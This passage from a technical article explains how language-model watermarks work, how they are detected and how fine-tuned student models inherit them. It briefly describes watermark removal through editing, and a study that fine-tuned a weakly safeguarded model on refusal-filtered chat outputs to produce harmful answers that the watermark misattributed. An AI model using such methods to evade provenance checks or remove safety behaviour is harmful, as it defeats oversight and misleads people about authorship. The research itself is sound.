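Single-token non-distortion doesn't guarantee that the distribution of whole responses is unchanged. Suppose a response reaches the same window twice, and each time the model gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 0.5. Without a watermark, the four possible pairs of choices each have a probability of 0.25. Under Gumbel-max, the R values are the same both times, so half the keys produce "tea" twice, half produce "coffee" twice, and none produce one of each. Averaged over keys, each word still has a probability of 0.5 on each occasion, but the two choices are no longer independent.

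The usual fix is repeated context masking, in which the program keeps a list of the windows it has already marked in the current response and samples normally whenever one comes up again. SynthID-Text does this by default. TextSeal can instead use its other key the second time a window appears and sample normally only from the third. Sander and colleagues mostly left masking off in their tests because three-token windows seldom repeat within an answer.

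Masking within one response doesn't keep the joint distribution of several responses unchanged, because the program clears its list of windows each time. To do that, it must remember the windows from all the responses. Dathathri and colleagues allow for this, but it takes more computation and makes the watermark harder to detect. If an operator never cleared the list, it would soon contain all the common windows, and new text made of familiar phrases would carry little or no watermark.

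Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, prove that if the program uses the same key and window more than once, a scheme can preserve the distribution over many responses only by never changing any probability, which leaves no watermark. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for repeated queries of one prompt. Seeding the numbers by position in a long, fixed key sequence instead of by window does not solve the problem. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, point out that such a scheme can give only about as many different answers to a prompt as the sequence has starting points. They get more variety by letting the program jump ahead at random in the sequence.

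### What happens under one fixed key

An operator could draw a new key for every response, but an examiner would then have to try them all. If a test with one key has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a test that takes the best result from 1,000 keys will flag 63% of unmarked texts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys has to stay small, so the same combinations of key and window recur constantly.

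Under a single key, the tokens that could follow a given window have the same R values, or the same tournament bits, in every text the model writes. For example, key A from the first table gives "the" an R of 0.81 after "thanks for". With this key, the model picks "the" when the probabilities of "all", "the" and "your" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the prompt makes "your" the most likely word, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the model still picks "the", narrowly. It picks "all" only when "all" is much more likely than the other words, for example at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. A large collection of this model's output therefore contains "thanks for the" more often than the model's probabilities imply. Another key would have favoured a different word, and these biases cancel out over all possible keys, but the collection was generated with only one.

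A student model trained on text generated with a single key can learn the watermark's bias, because the text favors the same next tokens each time a given window appears. The guarantee that the average over keys is unchanged does not prevent this, because the training data contain no text from the other keys.

Wu and colleagues measure how much the watermarked distribution differs from the model's by the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Gumbel-max moves all the probability to the winning token, so the expected share moved is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.62 in the three-token example. The three tournament rounds in the table above move about 0.15.

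They also tested the schemes on text, generating 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and comparing each prompt's average perplexity with and without a watermark. On summaries, two unmarked runs differed by 0.30. Gumbel-max differed from the unmarked model by 1.89, close to KGW with a delta of 2 (2.08) and well above KGW with a delta of 1 (0.55). On translations, scored by overlap with a reference, Gumbel-max differed more from the unmarked model than KGW did at either setting. With only one response per prompt, the distortion-free schemes showed no significant difference in performance, but KGW showed one as delta rose. The 100-response figures count differences in either direction, so they measure how much the answers changed rather than how much worse they became.

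Wu and colleagues' own scheme lets an operator reduce this bias. It puts the tokens in a pseudorandom order and shifts probability from the first half of the distribution to the second. At full strength, which empties the first half, they detected 94.7% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the weakest setting they tried, the perplexity gap between marked and unmarked summaries was almost as small as the gap between two unmarked runs, but the detection rate fell to 40.7%.

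Results on code in *TextSeal* may show the effect of a fixed preference. At each of two temperatures, the watermarked model solved six fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems than the unmarked one. Every problem that failed only with the watermark failed because the program used a type annotation without importing it. Sander and colleagues found similar variation on a subset of their benchmarks when they changed the random seeds and keys, and concluded that the watermark does no systematic harm. This is consistent with one key happening to disfavour an import line at the top of program after program, while another key would not.

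### How the families compare

| | KGW | Gumbel-max | SynthID-Text | TextSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over keys, single token | shifted towards green | unchanged | unchanged with two competitors | unchanged |
| Two answers to one prompt | vary | identical | vary, less with more rounds | vary, less with a smaller alpha |
| What strengthens the mark | a larger delta | only more entropy, e.g. a higher temperature | more rounds | an alpha nearer 0 |
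| Added generation time | 0.28% | 0.26% | 0.57% (Google), 0.4–1.1% (Meta) | 0.1–0.3% |

The distortion-free schemes have a clear advantage over KGW in the quality of single answers. TextSeal's evidence agrees with Google's. Across 12 benchmarks, the watermarked and unmarked versions of a 27-billion-parameter model had the same average accuracy at one temperature (70.6%) and nearly the same at another (69.1% and 69.3%). Human raters made 6,000 comparisons in five languages and judged 79% of them ties. In the rest, they preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times.

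Researchers agree less about which distortion-free scheme is easiest to detect. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text beat Gumbel-max on texts of equal length, especially at low temperatures, and kept more diversity for a given detection rate. The two performed about equally at high entropy. But Gumbel-max came first in the Dickens tests by Fernandez and colleagues. Several of them also developed TextSeal at Meta, and *TextSeal* reports that its two-key version beats SynthID-Text at every level of diversity.

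Google's and Meta's researchers thus each rank their own scheme above the other's, but they used different methods to detect SynthID-Text. Google's team used a detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. Meta's team used a fixed statistical test, arguing that a learned detector can't guarantee a false-positive rate and did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also couldn't reproduce Google's results with the learned detector. So Google's ranking applies when an examiner can train a detector on similar text, and Meta's applies when the examiner needs a p-value.

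## Testing a text for a watermark

To test a text, the examiner splits it into tokens, uses the key to recompute the green list, R values or tournament bits at each position, and adds up a score. The null hypothesis is that the writer did not know the key. The hypothesis that a human wrote the text would be harder to test, because nobody can write down the probabilities of all human writing. Wang and colleagues explain in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* that the key removes this problem. A writer without the key, whether human or machine, picks green tokens only by chance, and the examiner can calculate what scores chance would produce.

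### Counting green tokens

Under the null hypothesis, each token is green with probability gamma. A text of T tokens then contains gamma·T green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of sqrt(T·gamma·(1 − gamma)). If G is the number of green tokens in the text, the KGW statistic gives its distance above the average in standard deviations:

z = (G − gamma·T) / sqrt(T·gamma·(1 − gamma))

Suppose 100 of 200 tokens are green and gamma is 0.25. About 50 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is about 8.2.

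In long texts written without the key, z roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so it can be converted into a p-value. A z of 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 100,000, and a z of 5 to about 3 in 10 million. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 barely reduces detection when the watermark is strong. In 200-token texts with gamma at 0.25 and delta at 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4% of marked texts at a threshold of 4 and 98.8% at 5. With a weaker watermark (delta at 1), detection fell from 72.9% to 48.2%.

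### Where the normal curve fails

The green count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in T flips of a biased coin. When gamma is below one half, this distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal curve, so the normal curve makes high counts look rarer than they are. For 100 green tokens out of 200, the normal curve gives a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the exact binomial tail is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 170 times larger. The error can be greater in short texts. For 28 green tokens out of 36, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the normal curve and gave a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the exact figure is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

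None of these corrections would change a verdict, but they matter near a strict threshold. Suppose an examiner wants at most one false positive per million texts of 256 tokens. With gamma at 0.25, the normal approximation gives a threshold of 97 green tokens, but about 3.5 per million unmarked texts would reach it.

Early experiments were too small to reveal such errors, since they typically tested only about 500 unmarked texts. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages, each under ten keys, which gave a million results for every scheme and window length. False positives were far more common than the z-test predicted, especially with short windows. They estimated that the z-test would need windows much longer than eight tokens to give reliable p-values,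 but windows that long would make the watermark fragile. Exact tests brought the predicted false positive rate closer to the observed rate, but a difference remained because human writing also contains repetition.

### Counting each pair once

The binomial calculation treats tokens as independent trials, but they are not independent when text repeats. The green list depends only on the key and the window, so the same token with the same window always gives the same result.

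Suppose a person writes a 200-token list in which one combination of line break and bullet accounts for 50 tokens. If the key makes that combination green, the text will contain those 50 green tokens plus about 37 or 38 of the other 150, for a z of about 6. With gamma at 0.25, one key in four would make the combination green, so the writer has a one in four chance of being falsely accused. Fernandez and colleagues found a real case in a Wikipedia article about a genus of thrips, a kind of insect. The green-list test gave the article a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because it contained a long run of line breaks.

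Scoring each pair of window and token only once fixes this. In the bullet example, the 50 repeats then count as one token and z falls to around zero. Fernandez and colleagues also tried scoring only the first token after each distinct window, which discards more evidence. Scoring each pair once brought the measured false-positive rates into line with the theory, except with a window of zero, where the theory still slightly understated them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested this rule, and noted that it can also make detection more sensitive, because repeated phrases are usually predictable and carry little of the watermark.

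This rule works only within a single text. It doesn't prevent false positives when thousands of people paste the same licence or disclaimer into their documents and that passage happens to score highly under the operator's key. The false-positive rate is an average over possible keys, so the rate under the operator's single key can be higher.

### Scoring Gumbel-max text

A Gumbel-max examiner recovers the R value of each token in the text and computes

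S = sum of −ln(1 − R)

The logarithm gives extra weight to values very close to 1, which are the strongest evidence. An R of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the score, 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6.

In text written without the key, R is uniform between 0 and 1, so each term has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The sum of T such terms has a Gamma distribution with shape T, which has a mean of T and a standard deviation of sqrt(T). The p-value is the probability that this sum exceeds S. A total of 150 over 100 tokens is five standard deviations above the mean. A normal approximation gives a p-value of 3 in 10 million, but the Gamma distribution gives 6 in a million, about 20 times more.

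In watermarked text, the expected term depends on the probability p that the model gave the chosen token. It is 1.5 when p is 0.5 and about 2.3 when p is 0.2. When p is 0.99, it is 1.006, almost the same as in unmarked text. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 1.78.

### SynthID-Text's two kinds of detector

The simplest SynthID-Text score is the share of ones among all the tournament bits. With 30 rounds, a text of 200 tokens has 6,000 bits. Without a watermark, half would be ones on average, with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points. A text with 52% ones is therefore 3.1 standard deviations above average, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. An examiner can improve the test by giving more weight to the early rounds, which carry more of the watermark. The mean and variance of the weighted score are also known, so the examiner can still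 convert it into a p-value.

Google DeepMind's documentation for its open-source code recommends setting a separate threshold for each text length when using this weighted mean. For example, the standard deviation is twice as large in a 50-token text as in a 200-token text, so 52% ones would be unremarkable in the shorter text.

The documentation describes a second detector, the Bayesian one, as more powerful. Google's researchers used this learned detector when they compared SynthID-Text with Gumbel-max. Unlike a p-value, its output is the probability that a text has a watermark, but that probability depends on how common watermarked text was among the detector's training examples.

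An examiner can also decline to give a verdict on doubtful texts, which are mostly short ones. Dathathri and colleagues did this to keep the true-positive rate at 95% and the false-positive rate at 1% among the texts that got a verdict.

Users of a deployed detector may not see a score. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that the detector for Gemini returned only a yes or a no, whereas the open-source version gives scores. A user who gets only a "yes" can't tell a borderline result from an overwhelming one.

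### How much text is enough

The power of a test is its true-positive rate at a given threshold. For KGW, Wang and colleagues derive the approximation

power ≈ Φ( (sqrt(T)·(g′ − gamma) − q·sqrt(gamma·(1 − gamma))) / sqrt(c·g′·(1 − g′)) )

Here q is the threshold for z, g′ is the probability of a green token after the shift, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal distribution below that point. The constant c adjusts for dependence between nearby tokens and is 1 if they are independent.

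The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the random variation grows only with the square root of T. The table shows the power the formula gives for a weak watermark, with gamma = 0.25, delta = 1 and c = 1.

| Tokens | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 31% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 79% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

These figures are optimistic for ordinary text. For 200 tokens at a threshold of z = 4, the formula gives a detection rate of 99.8%, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured 72.9% with the same gamma and delta. The most likely reason is the assumption, questioned above, that the green mass stays close to gamma. Of 500 texts in the stronger setting (gamma 0.5, delta 2), they detected all 375 with the highest spike entropy, so all of the misses were in the lowest quarter.

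Wang and colleagues based their reported close match between predicted and measured green shares on a nearly linear relationship, with an R² of at least 0.98. But they fitted the slope, so predictions that were too high by a constant factor would also have produced a high R². They also checked whether the green counts followed a normal curve, and found small deviations in the tails. The normal curve is accurate enough to predict power at the 5% false-positive rate they used, but an accusation usually requires a p-value far out in the tail, where the curve fits less well.

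The formula is still useful for comparing settings. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a green list of only 10% of the vocabulary gave the best balance between average z and perplexity. Wang and colleagues favour a larger list when the operator wants to detect at least 80% of marked texts. With delta at 2, for instance, green lists of 10% and 38% distort the distribution about equally. In 50-token texts, the smaller list gives a higher average z (8.3 against 6.4), but its green counts vary more from text to text. By the formula, the smaller list would miss about 0.8% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and the larger list about 0.4%.

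Raising the temperature increases the entropy, which gives the test more power. Fernandez and colleagues had Guanaco-7B, an early open chat model, answer 1,000 prompts and scored about 150 tokens per answer. Using Gumbel-max with a four-token window, they detected 43% of the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and 80% at 1.1, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

### Giving more weight to open choices

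Predictable tokens add random variation to the score without adding evidence. Suppose a Gumbel-max text has 100 tokens like the three-way choice above, which score 1.78 on average, and 100 forced tokens, which score 1 on average. The total is 78 above the total expected by chance, and the standard deviation is sqrt(200), so the text scores 5.5 standard deviations above chance. If the examiner multiplies the scores of the forced tokens by 0.1, the standard deviation falls to about 10 and the same text scores 7.8 standard deviations above chance.

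TextSeal's detector gives low-entropy tokens less weight, whereas SWEET skips them altogether. It first combines each token's scores under the two keys, in proportion to how often the program used each key. It then multiplies the result by a weight that rises from 0.1 for the lowest entropy in the text to 1 for the highest. With these weights, the sum of exponential terms no longer follows a Gamma distribution exactly, so Sander and colleagues approximate it with the Gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance.

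The examiner has to estimate the entropy by running a language model over the text, but it doesn't have to be the model that wrote it:

| Entropy estimate | Typical p-value | Memory | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁴·⁸ | none | 0.007 ms |
| Compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model | 10⁻⁶·² | 1.4 GB | 0.115 ms |
| The original 27-billion-parameter model | 10⁻⁸·² | 50.1 GB | 0.213 ms |

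In theory, an examiner who knew the exact probability of every token could do better still. Fernandez and colleagues derived the optimal score for that case and got extremely low p-values on unedited text. But any editing raised the p-values to at least those of the ordinary score, because each edit changes the probabilities the model computes for all later tokens.

Sander and colleagues ran the detector on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens to check that the weighting didn't create false positives. The measured false-positive rate stayed at or below the intended rate. A million passages should produce about 100 false positives at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 but only one at 1 in a million, so the check provides little evidence about thresholds much stricter than that. Confidence in a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ therefore depends on the mathematics and the quality of the hash function.

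### What editing does to the score

A token still provides evidence of the watermark only if it and all k tokens in its window are unchanged. If an editor replaces 30% of the tokens at random, the share that still provides evidence is 0.7 to the power k + 1, which is 49% for a one-token window and 17% for a four-token window. For the text with 100 green tokens out of 200, this would reduce z from 8.2 to about 4.0 with the one-token window and 1.4 with the four-token window.

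Fernandez and colleagues made this kind of edit to the Guanaco answers. The table gives the share of answers they detected as watermarked at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, with Gumbel-max at a temperature of 1 and KGW at a delta of 3.

| Window | Gumbel-max, unedited | Gumbel-max, edited | KGW, unedited | KGW, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 9% | 58% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 20% | 77% | 30% |
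| 4 | 71% | 6% | 76% | 3% |

A watermark with a window of zero should withstand editing best, but it left fewer tokens to score even before any edits. The answers were more repetitive, so counting each pair once left only about 100 tokens instead of 150.

Long texts can withstand much more editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider 1,000 tokens generated with the hard version of their scheme, with half the vocabulary green and a one-token window. An attacker who knows the green lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, which still leaves a z of 6.3. An attacker who doesn't know the lists would turn only about 200 red, leaving a z of about 19. Both figures are best cases for the examiner, since every token started out green.

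Small formatting changes can also affect the test. Removing a line break may change how the next word splits into tokens, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend standardising features such as spacing before computing the hashes.

### Finding a marked passage in a long document

When someone pastes marked text into a longer document, the extra green tokens remain, but the unmarked text adds random variation, which lowers z. If the 200-token passage with 100 green tokens becomes part of a 2,000-token report, the report has about 550 green tokens where chance would give 500. The report's z is 2.6, compared with 8.2 for the passage alone.

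A 12,000-token document contains about 72 million possible passages, and if the examiner tested them all, some would score highly by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the best p-value by the number of tests. TextSeal limits that number by testing only passages whose lengths are powers of two, starting at 64 tokens, with each passage overlapping the next of the same length by half. This leaves about 750 passages, so the correction multiplies the best p-value by only about 750. The detector also tests the whole document and combinations of up to five separate passages, then multiplies the best of the three results by 3. The method needs a true p-value for each passage, which is another reason Sander and colleagues avoided SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector.

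One experiment tested the search by inserting 400 marked tokens into unmarked Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave p-values below 10⁻⁴ at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the text had the watermark. The marked text was generated at a temperature of 1 to strengthen the signal, so more predictable marked text would be harder to find.

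Scattered text is also harder to find. In an 8,000-token document, the search succeeded when Sander and colleagues split the 400 tokens into up to three pieces, but failed with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. The correction has to allow for all of the roughly 250 billion ways to choose five passages from the 500 or so that the search considers in a document of that length.

After the whole document passes the test, TextSeal can mark the likely boundaries of each passage by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens. It makes no correction at this stage, so the p-value applies to the document, not to any one highlighted sentence.

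A similar correction applies when an operator gives every user a different key to trace a text to an account. Fernandez and colleagues simulated this with texts averaging 149 tokens and an overall false-positive rate of 1 in a million. With ten users, they traced 69% of KGW texts and 61% of Gumbel-max texts to the right user. With 10,000 users, they traced 55% and 46%. Almost all the unedited texts they failed to trace fell below the detection threshold, and they saw no text pass the threshold but point to the wrong user.

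## How a fine-tuned model learns the watermark

A student model can learn a watermark without access to the teacher's key, green lists or R values. The teacher's text contains favoured tokens more often than unwatermarked text would, and ordinary fine-tuning on that text reproduces some of this excess in the student's output.

### What a training step does

Let q be the student's probability for the token that came next in the training text. A step that reduces the loss raises the logit of that token in proportion to 1 − q, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Over many occurrences of the same context, the average push on a token's logit is proportional to

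teacher's probability with the watermark − student's probability

The push disappears only when the two are equal, so training moves the student towards the watermarked distribution. In the earlier KGW example, the watermark raised the probability of "your" after "thanks for" from 0.15 to 0.78. If the student starts with the unwatermarked probabilities, the average push is +0.63 for "your", −0.33 for "all", −0.24 for "the" and −0.06 for "that". Without the watermark, all four pushes would be zero. In practice, fine-tuning stops long before the two distributions match, because each context is rare and the same weights determine the predictions for all contexts.

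A student learns the watermark better from some green tokens than from others. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) works out how a training step on one token changes the student's green mass g, its total probability for green tokens, assuming that training can move each logit independently. Apart from a constant that is the same for every token, the change is proportional to q(1 − g) for a green token and −q·g for a red one, where q is the student's probability for that token. Suppose "all" (0.44) and "that" (0.08) are the green words in the example. With the constant included, a small step on "all" raises the green mass more than 15 times as much as the same step on "that", because a slightly higher logit barely changes the probability of an unlikely word.

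Xu and colleagues therefore replace KGW's uniform delta with a boost that is largest for green tokens to which a small stand-in for the student already gives high probability. On grade-school maths problems, this lowered the p-value of the test on the student from 0.09 to 0.01, with the teacher equally accurate under both schemes.

When the context allows only one plausible next token, the student model learns almost nothing about the watermark from it, because the token's probability is close to 1 with or without the key. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) argues that the student therefore learns which tokens the key makes more likely mainly where several continuations are about equally plausible, and the paper's test scores only those positions.

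### One window at a time

The green lists for different windows are unrelated, so learning the list after "thanks for" doesn't help a student learn the list after "thanks to". The student has to learn each list separately, from text that contains that window. It can combine examples from different kinds of text, because "thanks for" has the same green list in a letter as in a speech.

The length of the window therefore determines how many training examples the student gets for each list. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In a training set of 164 million tokens, each one-token window appears about 5,000 times on average. There are about a billion possible two-token windows, or six for every token in the training set. Some pairs, such as "of the", appear very often, but most appear rarely or never. A window of zero is the easiest to learn, because every token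 in the training set is an example for the same list.

An experiment with several languages supports this account. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model on watermarked English text, prompted it with Wikipedia articles in different languages, and tested its output for the watermark. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages, which share few windows with the training text.

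### Learning from logits and from samples

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well student models learn different watermarking schemes. They wanted openly released models to write watermarked text by default, since anyone who runs such a model can leave out the watermarking step. They were not trying to catch unauthorised training.

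The experiments compared two ways of training the student model. In the first, the student learns from the teacher's logits. At every position in ordinary human text, training moves the student's whole next-token distribution towards the teacher's watermarked one. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary. In the second, the teacher writes watermarked text, here 640,000 samples of 256 tokens each, and the student trains on it in the usual way, as in distillation through an API.

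The teacher and the student were both Llama 2 7B, and both methods used 5,000 training steps and about 164 million tokens. KGW used a gamma of 0.25. Gu and colleagues then generated 5,000 passages of 200 tokens from each student with ordinary sampling and ran the authorship test on each passage. The table gives the median p-values, which would be about 0.5 for an unmarked model.

| Scheme | Window | Teacher | Student, from logits | Student, from samples | AUROC, from samples |
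|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, delta 2 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 |
| KGW, delta 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |
| KGW, delta 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| KGW, delta 1 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| KGW, delta 1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.98 |
| Gumbel-max | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.88 |
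| Gumbel-max | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

With a window of zero, the watermark in the students' text was about as strong as in the teacher's. With a window of one token, it was much weaker but still clear. With two tokens, a single passage from a KGW student showed almost no watermark, although the teacher's watermark was as easy to detect as with the shorter windows.

Training on logits instead of samples helped students learn the KGW watermark, because logits give the probability of every token while a sample is a single draw. It did not help with Gumbel-max. Under a fixed key, Gumbel-max gives the winning token a probability of 1, so the sampled token contains the same information as the full distribution.

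Repetition may explain some of the Gumbel-max students' results. With a two-token window, 34% of the three-token sequences were duplicates in both the teacher's text and the text of the student that learned from samples, compared with 3% in the original model's text. The test scored every repeat, which can make p-values too low. The student that learned from logits repeated itself much less (11%) and still had a median p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹², so repetition doesn't explain the whole effect.

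Gu and colleagues also tried a scheme that takes its random numbers from a position in a fixed key sequence instead of a window of preceding tokens, and students learned it too. With 256 possible starting points in the sequence, the student trained on samples reached the lowest p-value the test could give (10⁻⁴), while the one trained on logits reached only 0.08. They suggest this is because each sample follows the key sequence from a single starting point, whereas the human text used to train the logits student contains no information about the key sequence.

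### Why weaker marks take more data

Gu and colleagues conclude that low-distortion watermarks are harder to learn. They use "distortion" loosely to mean how much a watermark changes the model's output, and they count a longer window as less distortion. But models can still learn distortion-free watermarks. Gumbel-max leaves the output distribution unchanged when averaged over keys, yet with a two-token window, students learned it far more strongly than they learned KGW. A student trains on text from a single key, under which Gumbel-max changes the distribution more than KGW usually does.

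Gu and colleagues also confirmed the role of the single key by watermarking half of the training samples with one key and half with another. The student learned both patterns, but only weakly. For KGW with a one-token window, the median p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ with a single key to 0.01 under the first key and 0.03 under the second.

More training can make up for a weak watermark. Gu and colleagues trained a student on logits, using KGW with a two-token window. When they trained it for five times as long, the median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012. In other runs, they varied the training data from 5 million to 164 million tokens, and detection was still improving at the upper end.

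A watermark too weak to detect in one passage can be detected by combining the scores of many. A p-value of 0.1 for one passage corresponds to a score 1.28 standard deviations above chance. If 25 independent passages each scored that high, their combined score would be 6.4 standard deviations above chance, for a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

Pythia 1.4B is smaller than Llama 2 and uses a different tokenizer, but it learned the watermark from Llama 2's samples nearly as well as Llama 2 did. Its median p-value was 4 × 10⁻⁶ for KGW with a one-token window. The subject of the text mattered more than the choice of student. For Gumbel-max with a two-token window, the Llama 2 student's median p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on news and 2 × 10⁻⁷ on Wikipedia articles.

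Lowering the student's temperature strengthened the watermark, because the student chose its most likely token more often. Under KGW with a one-token window, the median p-value fell from about 10⁻⁶ at a temperature of 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁹ when the student always chose the most likely token. Lowering the teacher's temperature has the opposite effect, because it reduces the entropy available for watermarking the training data.

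Inheritance can also make the authorship test point to the wrong model. Gu and colleagues took watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat 7B, removed the refusals, and used the rest to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a model with few safeguards. On a set of toxic questions, the fine-tuned Alpaca gave harmful answers 71% of the time, while Llama 2-Chat gave none. The watermark test gave Alpaca's harmful answers a median p-value of 0.002, so an examiner might have wrongly attributed them to Llama 2-Chat.

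### Window length and training settings

Gu and colleagues trained their student models only on watermarked text, and used ten times as much of it as Sander and colleagues did in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. To study window length, Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 7B continue the openings of English Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on about 16 million tokens of this text, all of it watermarked, and tested 30,000 tokens of the student's output. The table gives the average base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so −10 means a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. The rows for training text use passages of 100 tokens.

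| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, training text | −8.6 | −6.4 | −6.7 |
| KGW, student | −43.7 | −10.2 | −1.4 |
| Gumbel-max, training text | −7.7 | −7.6 | −7.1 |
| Gumbel-max, student | −47.2 | −18.4 | −2.8 |

The watermark was about equally easy to detect in the training text at every window length, with differences well within the variation between passages. In the student models' text, it almost disappeared as the window grew. An unmarked model would average −0.4 on this scale, so −1.4 is only weak evidence of a watermark. The Gumbel-max result for the four-token window is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

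Sander and colleagues give two reasons why a watermark with a short window is easier to detect in a student model. With a short window, each combination of window and next token recurs more often during training, so the student memorises it better. A larger share of the tokens in a later test also follow a window that appeared in the student's training data. An operator who chooses a long window to make the watermark less noticeable and harder to steal therefore loses much of the ability to trace it into other models.

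In a separate experiment, Sander and colleagues varied how they trained the student. They used 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, that Llama-2-chat-7B had generated with the KGW watermark, using a two-token window and a delta of 3. They tested 10,000 of the student's next-token predictions on new watermarked text.

| Setting | Values tried | Average log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
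| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | −32.4, −49.6, −58.0 |
| Passes through the data | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −20.8, −29.2, −33.2, −34.8 |
| Weights trained | all, Q-LoRA | −32.4, −11.0 |
| Student size (parameters) | 7 billion, 13 billion | −32.4, −33.2 |

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Raising it tenfold nearly doubled the exponent. Repeated passes through the data also strengthened the watermark's trace, but most of the effect came from the first pass. The trace was much weaker with Q-LoRA, which saves memory by compressing and freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices. In general, the more closely the student fitted its training data, the easier the watermark was to detect.

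The larger student showed no clear difference. The standard setting of three passes gave −32.4 in one comparison and −33.2 in another, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. Two sizes of one model family are too few to establish how inheritance changes with scale.

### Distortion-free marks in reasoning models

More recent work uses reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solve 5,000 maths problems under three distortion-free watermarking schemes, all with a three-token window. They discarded solutions that were wrong, unfinished or repetitive, and trained Qwen2.5-3B on the rest.

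| Scheme | Solutions kept | Student's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 10⁻²⁴·⁸ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 10⁻³⁵·⁸ |
| SynthID-Text, 10 rounds | 2,408 | 10⁻¹³·⁵ |

TextSeal led partly because its student had more training data, since more of the Gumbel-max solutions had loops and failed the filter. When Sander and colleagues gave each student the same number of solutions, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace. This agrees with the experiment on mixed keys, since TextSeal divides its text between two keys.

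These results show that a student can inherit a watermark with a three-token window, even when trained on only about 2,000 solutions through small additional matrices. But the trace in each token was tiny. The test fed the student its own training text and scored at least 1.4 million of its predictions. Under Gumbel-max, unmarked predictions score 1 on average, and with that many predictions, an average of about 1.009 is enough for a p-value of 10⁻²⁵.

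Sander and colleagues also found that the signal was stronger where the student was uncertain. Giving those positions more weight improved TextSeal's p-value from about 10⁻⁸⁴ to 10⁻¹¹⁰. (Both are far lower than the 10⁻³⁶ that *TextSeal* gives elsewhere for what appears to be the same student, so only the comparison between them is informative.)

The trace is much harder to find in text that the student writes itself. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 students of various designs on maths solutions that the same DeepSeek model had written with TextSeal. They looked for an excess of favoured tokens in the students' answers, without using the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this method detected 29% of the students when the window was one token, and 1.3% when it was three. It also lost most of its power when the teacher had written at a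 low temperature. Another test, which compares the directions in which marked and suspect texts would push a third model's weights, detected 45% of the students at a window of three, so many of the students that the token count missed had still inherited some trace.

### A mark in the teacher's own weights

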